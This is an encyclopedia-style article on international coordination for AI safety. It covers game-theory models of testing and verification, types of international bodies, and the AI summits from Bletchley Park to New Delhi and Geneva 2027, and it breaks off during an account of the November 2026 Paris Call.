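# International coordination on AI safety: standing bodies, new institutions and ad hoc summits

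## Why states coordinate on AI safety, and the forms coordination takes

International coordination on AI safety is the work governments do together to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. The dangers include accidents, loss of human control over a system, and deliberate misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Governments coordinate through United Nations bodies, clubs such as the G7, links between national testing agencies, treaty organisations, and summits, including the series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. No authority oversees them all, and political scientists call such a set of overlapping bodies a regime complex.

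### Why national rules fall short

A government can order developers on its own territory to test their models. It can't order foreign developers to do the same, even though its citizens can use their models over the internet and misuse or accidents may cause harm across borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) concluded in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that this cross-border access and harm may make national regulation ineffective even within the state that adopts it. Their examples include AI that can invent dangerous chemicals and AI that searches software for weaknesses. A country could ban both at home and still suffer an attack prepared with a foreign model.

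Safeguards also take time and money, and a state that imposes them may worry that a rival will not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that lawmakers in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, appeared to be backing off from ambitious rules for large-scale AI so as not to fall behind each other. In Congress, lobbyists argued that strict safety rules would hand the American lead to China. The Chinese government retreated from stricter proposals amid discussion that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. This is evidence that politicians fear falling behind, but it doesn't establish how much ground a cautious country would lose.

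*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that question with a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning what the leader has already found out. Diffusion diminishes as the gap closes, so a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its lead in months would suggest. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from measurements of real countries. One-sided caution therefore gains some time, but it can also backfire. In the same example, some domestic rules lowered the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the chance for the world as a whole. They slowed the leader late in the process, when the follower could catch up and both systems were already very capable.

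### The testing game and the form game

In a simple example, two states, A and B, each decide whether to make their developers test models before release. Testing costs a state 3 units and spares each of the two states 2 units of harm. If both test, each avoids 4 units of harm at a cost of 3, for a gain of 1. If only A tests, A loses 1 (2 − 3) and B gains 2 at no cost. If neither tests, both get 0.

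| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| A does not test | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B tests, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by not testing. If B does not test, A gets −1 by testing and 0 by not testing. Either way, testing leaves A worse off by 1, and the same is true for B. So neither tests and both get 0, although both would prefer the outcome in which both test and each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An announcement does not solve it, because even if A says it will test and B believes it, B still does best by not testing and A still does best by breaking its word.

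Being able to detect and punish cheating helps states cooperate. Suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a state that skips its tests, and the other state then imposes a loss of *F* on it, perhaps by withholding chips. Skipping the tests saves 1, so testing is the better choice when *p* × *F* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4, inspectors must catch more than one cheat in four. If there is no chance of detection, no penalty is large enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes verification, in which someone other than the party making a promise checks what that party is doing, from enforcement, which changes what a cheat stands to gain.

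States can deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating. In a testing game repeated every month, each state could test until it finds the other cheating, then stop for good. A cheat collects 2 a month instead of 1 until discovery, and 0 instead of 1 from then on. If each state values next month's payoff at 90% of this month's, honesty is the better choice when a cheat would be discovered after six months or less, and cheating is better when discovery would take seven or more. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, doubted that repetition alone would prevent cheating, because a state may not survive to play the later rounds and the stakes are so high that fear of exploitation will push each one to defect unless they have an agreement.

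Even when every country complies with an agreement, the time available to respond to a violation can shrink. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a joint pause, so a follower that secretly restarted development would reach the frozen frontier in 12 months at the start of the pause, but in 5.74 months two years later. Deterring a faster catch-up takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to the two countries after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

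Choosing a form for reporting AI incidents is a different kind of problem. Two states can each use form X or form Y. If they use the same one, they can pool their reports and each gains 1; if they use different ones, both get 0. An announcement is enough to coordinate them, without inspectors. Once A says it will use X and B believes it, B's best choice is X, and A would lose its own gain by switching. Stein called such arrangements self-enforcing in a strict sense, meaning that deviating itself causes an immediate loss, without anyone having to retaliate. Agreement is harder if A has already built its database around X and B has built one around Y, since each would prefer that the other switch. They may bargain for a long time, but once they settle on a form, neither has a reason to cheat.

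It can be hard to tell which game a real problem resembles, and small changes in the numbers can change the answer. If testing cost 1 instead of 3, A would gain 2 − 1 = 1 by testing whatever B did, and the two states would need no agreement. Suppose instead that testing still costs 3 but helps only when both states test, because a single untested model is enough to do the damage. Each state then avoids harm worth 4 if both test and avoids nothing otherwise. A state that tests alone loses 3, but one that is confident the other will test does better by testing (4 − 3 = 1) than by not testing (0). The two states therefore need assurance that the other will test, which inspections could provide without any penalty for not testing.

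Game theorists call this last case a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on such games, models the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, and standard-setting as a coordination game. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Governments that made this mistake with AI might delay a common incident form until they agreed on inspections that the form does not need.

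### The tasks

Writers on AI governance divide up the international work in different ways. Ho and colleagues listed eight functions; *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that covers 49 proposals for new bodies, sorted them into seven models. The tasks that bear most on safety are these:

- assessing evidence, so that governments share a picture of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate
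- setting standards for how developers test, secure and release their models
- testing models, jointly or by shared methods, which requires access that companies may not want to give
- reporting incidents in a common format, so that one country can learn from another's accident
- communicating in a crisis, which means knowing whom to call when an AI system does harm across a border or when one government suspects another of an attack
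- verifying promises, which Baker and colleagues split into checking that owners use their declared chips as they say, and checking that nobody is running undeclared ones
- building capacity in poorer states, through training, infrastructure and access to good systems; Ho and colleagues suggested that such access could also give states a reason to join an agreement.

Standards and report formats resemble the form game. Verification belongs with the testing game, and much of the equipment it needs does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues judged that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work could give some assurance with little preparation. Monitoring built into or attached to AI chips will probably remain possible to evade until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

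Higher stakes can give governments a reason to cheat on a task that otherwise only requires them to align their choices. Governments can easily agree on what an incident form should include, but after an embarrassing failure at its country's leading AI company, a government might prefer to keep quiet and read everyone else's reports. Stein expected arrangements that have to detect cheating to become more institutionalized than those that only have to align choices, which is one reason the form of a body matters.

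### The forms

A standing body exists between its meetings and has settled members and procedures. The most formal kind is the treaty organisation, which states set up by treaty. It has a secretariat, a permanent staff that prepares meetings and follows up decisions. The least formal arrangement is the ad hoc summit, where a government calls leaders or ministers together for a particular purpose, with no charter, fixed membership or permanent staff.

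Much diplomacy happens in between, and the standard account of it is Vabulas and Snidal's *Cooperation under Autonomy* (2020). The paper defines an informal intergovernmental organisation as a high-level association of three or more states with explicitly shared expectations and recurrent meetings, but no treaty or secretariat. "High-level" means that participants can commit their governments. The definition therefore excludes networks of technical officials, and it also excludes ad hoc conferences.

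| Form | Founding text | Who takes part | How it decides | Staff | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Treaty | States that ratify the treaty | By the treaty's rules | Permanent secretariat | The treaty binds its parties; decisions bind where the treaty says so | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Informal grouping | No treaty; at most a political statement | A settled group of states | Consensus of leaders or ministers | None of its own; members take turns in the chair | Normally none | G7 |
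| Network of agencies | Joint statement or memorandum | National agencies | Agreement among officials, within their agencies' powers | Small or borrowed | Normally none; each agency acts under its own country's law | The network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models |
| Summit series | None; each host sets an agenda | Guests of each host | Each guest chooses whether to sign the closing statement | The host's officials, new each time | Normally none | The AI summits since Bletchley Park |
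| Ad hoc summit | An invitation | Guests for the occasion | Each guest chooses whether to sign | The host's officials, for the duration | Normally none | The Rambouillet summit of 1975, as its organisers first intended it |

Each row describes a type, and real bodies fit these types to varying degrees. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) belongs in the top row, as does the United Nations, whose scientific panel on AI works under UN authority. *Soft Pooling* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2024) describes how informal groupings make collective decisions without creating legal obligations or handing authority to a separate body.

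The AI summit series is hard to classify. *Organization without delegation* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2013) excludes conference series from its category of informal organisations because attendees are invited guests, not members. By that test, the AI summits are not an informal organisation as long as each host chooses the guests, even if governments attend regularly. The article allows that a conference series may become an informal organisation as it gains structure. Even a single meeting can become one, as the Rambouillet summit did when it grew into the G7, although its organisers had planned it as a one-off.

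Vabulas and Snidal argue that states choose informal organisations when they want speed, flexibility, protection of their sovereignty or control over information, and when a crisis makes the future uncertain. States choose formal organisations when they want central operations or stronger commitments. Informal organisations can last. Of the 149 in the 2020 dataset, only 19 had ended without a successor by 2017, and the 94 that were still purely informal had an average age of 19 years. The other 36 had adopted a treaty, a secretariat or both; the 11 that adopted both took more than 20 years on average. These figures somewhat overstate how well informal organisations survive, since many are young and the dataset may miss those that left little trace. They also don't show how likely a one-off summit is to become something lasting, because the dataset excludes meetings that never recurred.

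Such counts also depend on how informal bodies are defined. *The new terrain of global governance* includes any international organisation whose founding text is non-binding, and finds that these bodies make up a third of international organisations in operation and are about as large as formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal used a stricter definition and found that informal bodies were smaller, with an average of 24 members compared with 37 for formal ones.

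### Binding and non-binding texts

A binding text, usually a treaty, creates obligations in international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty binding on the states that have joined it once it takes effect, as *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* notes. A treaty binds only its parties, and a state is free not to become one. A non-binding text, such as a declaration, communiqué or memorandum of understanding, records a political promise. A public promise by a state or company that no law or treaty enforces is usually called a voluntary commitment.

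Breaking a non-binding promise still damages a state's reputation, which may hamper it when it later wants to negotiate a treaty, as Vabulas and Snidal (2011) point out in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*. Binding promises also need enforcement. In the testing game, a treaty changes the result only if others can detect a breach and penalize it. Without inspectors, they have to rely on whistleblowers and spies to detect one.

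The legal force of a text also does not depend on the form of the body that produces it. Members of an informal grouping can sign a treaty, and a treaty organisation can issue non-binding guidelines. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a treaty, operated for 47 years with a borrowed secretariat before the World Trade Organization replaced it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards that have no legal force but expects national authorities to implement them, by statute or otherwise. Governments could likewise agree informally on a standard for testing AI models, which would legally bind developers only where a national legislature enacted it.

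## The AI summit series from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit in November 2023, and summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Switzerland will host the fifth, in Geneva, in June 2027. The series has no charter, so each host picks the subject, sends the invitations and circulates a closing text that the guests can sign or decline.

| Summit | Host | Who took part | Who endorsed the main texts | Who stayed out |
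|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | All of them, and New Zealand a year later | Nobody who attended |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | About 20 governments on one count, mostly online | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries | China |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | People from more than 100 countries | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | The United States and Britain |
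| New Delhi, 18–19 February 2026 | India | About 118 countries | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None of the leading AI powers |

### How a host-run summit works: Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023 while visiting Washington to meet President Joe Biden. He did not need a vote in any international body. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the speed of AI development as the main reason for acting and cited a warning from the week before, in which dozens of experts had compared the danger from AI to that of pandemics and nuclear weapons. In May, Sunak had discussed AI with the other G7 leaders at their Hiroshima summit and met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street.

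Sunak also had national reasons for hosting the summit. The announcement argued that Britain could act faster outside the EU, and it advertised the decision of Palantir, an American software company, to put its European AI headquarters in the UK. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) described the summit as an attempt to place Britain at the front of the global effort and reported that the Americans did not want to give up the lead. A week before the summit, Sunak had promised the world's first AI safety institute. On the summit's opening day, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American one.

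Some critics had objected in June that the world already had enough AI processes. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) accepted that Britain would have to coordinate with them, above all with the Global Partnership on AI, an existing group of governments, but thought the summit's focus on frontier AI set it apart. In the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials said they would invite a "small number of countries", along with academics, companies and civil society groups that had already thought about the subject. The introduction conceded that AI safety had no universally agreed definition, and defined it as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. The organisers concentrated on the few harms most likely to appear in frontier AI or in some specialised systems.

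About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Nobody was entitled to an invitation. Sunak said he had invited the countries most advanced in using AI, but the final list also included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and Indonesia, so every inhabited continent was represented. A host can call a summit quickly but cannot compel anyone to attend. Matthew Gill noted in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023) that key delegates confirmed very late.

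In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before the summit, Sunak acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded but defended the invitation, arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, who called for countries to work together against unintended harms from frontier models. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that Wu also sat in on the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time.

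The British government published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the talks, so officials must have settled most of the wording beforehand. Later summits are better documented. EU member states voted by correspondence on the Paris statement of 2025, and the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the vote closed at 19:09 on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Before the New Delhi summit, EU delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), with the wording in place and a blank for the number of signatory countries. Most of the bargaining therefore happens among officials in the weeks before a summit, and leaders mainly decide whether to sign.

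### What governments agreed at Bletchley

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that the developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them.

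The governments said they would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and each develop its own policies in response, "collaborating as appropriate" and recognising that national approaches might differ. It is hard to see how a government could break that promise, since it doesn't specify what anyone has to do. The testing game in the previous section depends on whether others can detect and punish cheating, but here the governments hadn't agreed on any conduct to cheat on. The signatories also didn't present the summit as a replacement for other bodies. The declaration refers to existing forums and "other relevant initiatives" five times, and lists future AI safety summits among the places where the work would continue.

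In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak called the Bletchley Declaration the first international statement on the nature of AI risks and stressed that every country present had signed it, including the United States and China.

On the second day, a smaller group agreed that governments and companies should work together on testing advanced models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, together with ten AI developers, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. China, the second AI power, was not on the list, although Wu was at the venue. The agreement therefore covered companies' conduct but had narrower support than the summit's most widely backed text, which committed its signatories to less.

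Britain also announced that its safety institute would be permanent, that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science, and that South Korea and France would host the next summits. Gill thought that two weeks earlier this package would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible, but the Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* called the outcome a jumble of platitudes. That complaint is fair for parts of the declaration but less so for the other announcements, because they gave named people and institutions work to do.

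According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. But Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, and most of the meetings took place online. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the summit covered safety, innovation and inclusivity, whereas Bletchley had dealt with safety. *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) reports that representatives of 20 governments, the European Commission and the United Nations attended, along with companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

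The leaders met on the first day of the Seoul summit. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the same ten countries and the EU that had joined the Bletchley testing statement. The participants treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they agreed to coordinate their research, which led to the network of safety institutes.

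Ministers from a wider group met the next day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a frontier AI model's capabilities would pose severe risks without measures to reduce them. One example was a model that could help people build chemical or biological weapons. This was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, though ministers had only agreed to work on proposals. China did not sign the leaders' text or the ministers' text.

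The companies made the most detailed promises of the whole series. Sixteen of them signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and others joined by February 2025. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would handle severe risks, in time for the summit in France. The commitments are voluntary, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, notes that they fall under three outcomes. Items 1 to 5 below concern managing risk, item 6 accountability inside the company, and items 7 and 8 openness to outsiders. Each company undertook to:

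1. assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training; the assessment should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, as appropriate, the results of outside tests
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, check whether a model has crossed them or is getting close, and explain how it chose them, with input from trusted parties such as its home government as appropriate
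3. explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for the weights of unreleased models (the numbers learned in training, which anyone who steals them can use to run the model)
4. set out what it will do when a model reaches or passes a threshold, and continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold; in the extreme, it will not develop or deploy the model at all
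5. keep investing in its ability to do all of this, and in checking that its safeguards are good enough
6. create internal rules to make sure it follows items 1 to 5, and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources that this takes
7. tell the public how it is carrying out items 1 to 6, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society; it should still share more detail with trusted parties, including its home government, as appropriate
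8. explain how outsiders take part, if they do at all, in assessing its models' risks, its safety framework and its compliance with that framework.

Item 4 is the strongest, because a company that accepts it has agreed in advance that there are models it will not build. But the company chooses the threshold, measures the model and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. It could comply fully by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it. Items 2 and 7 make that harder to hide, since the company has to explain its choice in public. They do not let anyone outside the company overrule it, and a company could satisfy item 8 by explaining that outsiders have no role.

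Computer Weekly quoted critics who wanted an international agreement on "red lines" that no developer could cross, and asked the British government when it would make the commitments mandatory. The government replied that they were a historic first. However, a leading Chinese developer did sign the same commitments as its American competitors, at a summit whose declarations China declined to sign.

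### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the "AI Action Summit", expanded it, and co-chaired it with India. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) records participants from more than 100 countries. The French organisers wanted to advance the public interest and narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries. The statement set out six priorities: wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and closer coordination of international governance. On safety, the signatories commended the work of Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not adopt the thresholds that ministers had agreed to work on nine months earlier.

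The new practical measures mostly concerned energy. The International Energy Agency announced an observatory to track how much electricity AI uses. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's agency for digital technology) led a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) counts 91 partners in the coalition, including 37 technology companies.

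Counts of the signatories vary because the list kept growing. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on the day. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives the later figure of 61 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed. The United States and Britain did not. (The Paris Call of November 2026 is a separate text, from a separate meeting.)

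The British government gave two reasons. Reuters quoted a spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, who said that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. A government spokesperson quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. France could have replied that national security had always been outside the summits' scope. A note at the head of the statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits it to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits. Britain had hosted the first of those and co-hosted the second.

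Washington gave no immediate reason for its refusal. The best evidence of its thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit the same day. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. If that was the American objection, it had little in common with Britain's. Britain wanted the text to be clearer about governance, which would have given Vance more to dislike.

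Agence Europe judged in *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* that the statement was weaker without the signatures of the United States and the United Kingdom. Most leading frontier developers are American, so a statement without the United States could do little to influence them through their own government. The missing signatures mattered less for work on energy or access in poorer countries, which the coalition could start without the two countries.

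### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its event the "AI Impact Summit", and The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* puts participation at about 118 countries. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that observers had expected the declaration on Friday but that it came out late on Saturday, 21 February, with the United States and China among its supporters. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also lists Britain, France and Russia as supporters.

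The much-quoted figure of 88 combines 86 countries with two international organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined in the next three days. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the new total of 91, which comprises 89 countries and the same two organisations.

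The declaration has seven parts, which India called chakras. They cover wider access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, AI for science, social empowerment, skills, and resilient and efficient systems. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government information page, adds that the signatories stressed international cooperation and respect for national sovereignty. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes that the principles are voluntary. Signing did not commit a government to test models, limit what its developers could build or report accidents.

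The companies' largest pledges were financial. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the summit had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*; Fortune's headline figure was $200 billion. Either sum could matter a great deal to India's economy, but building a data centre does not commit an investor to anything about the safety of the models that will run in it.

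The United States and China have now both endorsed two of the governments' declarations in this series, Bletchley's and New Delhi's. China did not endorse the statement in Seoul, where ministers took up shared thresholds, and the United States did not endorse the one in Paris. The Bletchley and New Delhi texts contained no specific requirements, which may help explain why both countries endorsed them. But the Paris statement was also non-binding and mostly general, and the United States still refused it. The US administration had changed three weeks earlier, and a government may reject even a vague text if it dislikes the subject. Four summits are too few to separate the effect of a text's wording from that of a government's view of its subject.

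### From safety to action to impact

The summ

its' texts changed along with their names. Governments discussed what the most capable models might do at Bletchley, but by New Delhi they were mainly discussing who would benefit from AI. South Korea began the shift by adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety, and France and India then made access, growth and development the main topics.

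The hosts had a reasonable case for a wider agenda. Few of the countries at New Delhi have a frontier developer to regulate, but all of them will use AI. India opened its declaration with a Sanskrit phrase, translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and argued that AI can only fulfil its promise if everyone shares in the benefits. A summit on the narrow Bletchley agenda would have given most of those governments little to do except listen. The wider agenda could also help safety, because access to good systems can give poorer states a reason to join an agreement, as Ho and colleagues suggested. However, the New Delhi declaration attached no safety conditions to access.

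Some critics wanted more from the wider agenda, while others thought the hosts should never have widened it. Fortune reported that many people had hoped New Delhi would help middle powers shape AI, so that American and Chinese companies would not keep most of the gains, and that some of them left with mixed feelings because investment had overshadowed binding commitments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had praised Sunak in 2023 for bringing the world together on safety, but Amodei later called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and asked for more attention to the technology's security risks and to how fast it was advancing.

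The second complaint has stronger evidence. Ministers agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds, but neither of the next two declarations took the work forward. France and India broke no rule, because the participants at one summit cannot commit the next host to an agenda, and there was no permanent staff to raise the item again. A narrow summit also has a weakness. The Seoul meeting, which centred on safety, produced the most precise texts but lost China's support.

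### Geneva 2027

Switzerland will host the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The government's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The summit will run back to back with AI for Good, the International Telecommunication Union's yearly conference, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Road to Geneva, a programme of preparatory events, is open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society.

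The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as the government's delegate for the summit. The council expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political outcome. It did not announce a text for governments to sign.

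Like Sunak, the Swiss want their own country to benefit from the summit. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, told a conference in September that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, as Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported. He said that the state's own contribution came under "trust", and that one country alone could not answer many of the open questions about regulating AI. Officials have also told reporters that they want to stress international law and fundamental rights, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026).

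Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports that Swiss officials said they wanted to establish "stable and effective processes" for global discussions on AI governance, which is the aim that matters most for the future of the series.

### Is the series still ad hoc?

The choice of hosts has become fairly orderly, with hosts now lined up two years ahead. In June 2025, Switzerland first offered to hold a summit, in the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). It then prepared with India, the host before it. In January 2026, the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) confirmed that funding was in place and that the final decision would be made at the New Delhi summit. Swissinfo reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced Geneva as the venue there and said that Switzerland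 would work with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028. Experience also passes from one host to the next, since Britain co-hosted Seoul after Bletchley and India co-chaired Paris before its own summit.

Most of the rest is still ad hoc. The host country pays for the summit, and its officials prepare it. The host decides whom to invite, so attending one summit gives a country no right to attend the next. It also chooses the subject, which is how the series moved from biological weapons to energy use in two years. A new declaration does not replace earlier ones. New Zealand was able to join the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit, and the United States remained a signatory to it while refusing to sign the Paris declaration.

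The Swiss plan for stable processes might still turn the summit series into an informal organisation in Vabulas and Snidal's sense, which requires participants to be members rather than guests. A settled list of participants with some say over the agenda would meet that requirement, but arranging more future hosts would not.

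## One-off summits: the Paris Call and Bridgetown

In November 2026, governments met twice to discuss AI safety outside the summit series or any other regular schedule of meetings. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France held a meeting, partly by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies. On 23 November, Barbados and the United Nations co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the organisers had planned without a negotiated text.

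| | Paris meeting, 9 November | Bridgetown summit, 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | Macron | Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general |
| Trigger | Fast progress in AI, and talks with AI companies at the G7 summit in June | Incidents involving AI models, and concern at the UN General Assembly in September |
| Guests | About 50 people, including the leaders of eight other countries | About 150 expected, including ministers, companies and scientists |
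| Subject | Risks from the most advanced models | Risks from AI of all kinds, and access to it, but not military uses |
| Text | The Paris Call, open to new signatories | A call by the hosts for talks on a risk management framework |
| Follow-up | More signatures | UN, Swiss and G20 meetings in 2027 |

### How the Paris meeting came about

Macron had already raised the subject in existing forums. In June, as host of the G7 summit in Évian, he urged wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI. Newsday (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the summit that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails. A week earlier, the Trump administration had stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful AI, which overshadowed the discussion. In September, France invited large technology companies to take part in a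 UN Security Council meeting for the first time, as its foreign minister recalled in Sada El-Balad's *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي*.

The Élysée presented the November meeting as a continuation of the Évian talks, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone took part, along with executives from seven AI companies, officials from the UN and the OECD, and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. The German news agency dpa, in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, noted that the guest list included no official EU representative and asked whether France was bypassing the EU. Neither account mentions a Chinese official.

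Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, joined the call, although President Trump had told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Joining didn't commit the United States to anything, and it didn't sign.

### Who signed, and when

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list that the Canadian prime minister's office published for 9 November:

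- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four civil society groups: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Macron wrote the same day that he had secured commitments from everyone, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But the official list of endorsers omits the leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, who had taken part. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* nevertheless counted Japan among the first endorsers. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International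 security of the AI* (2026).

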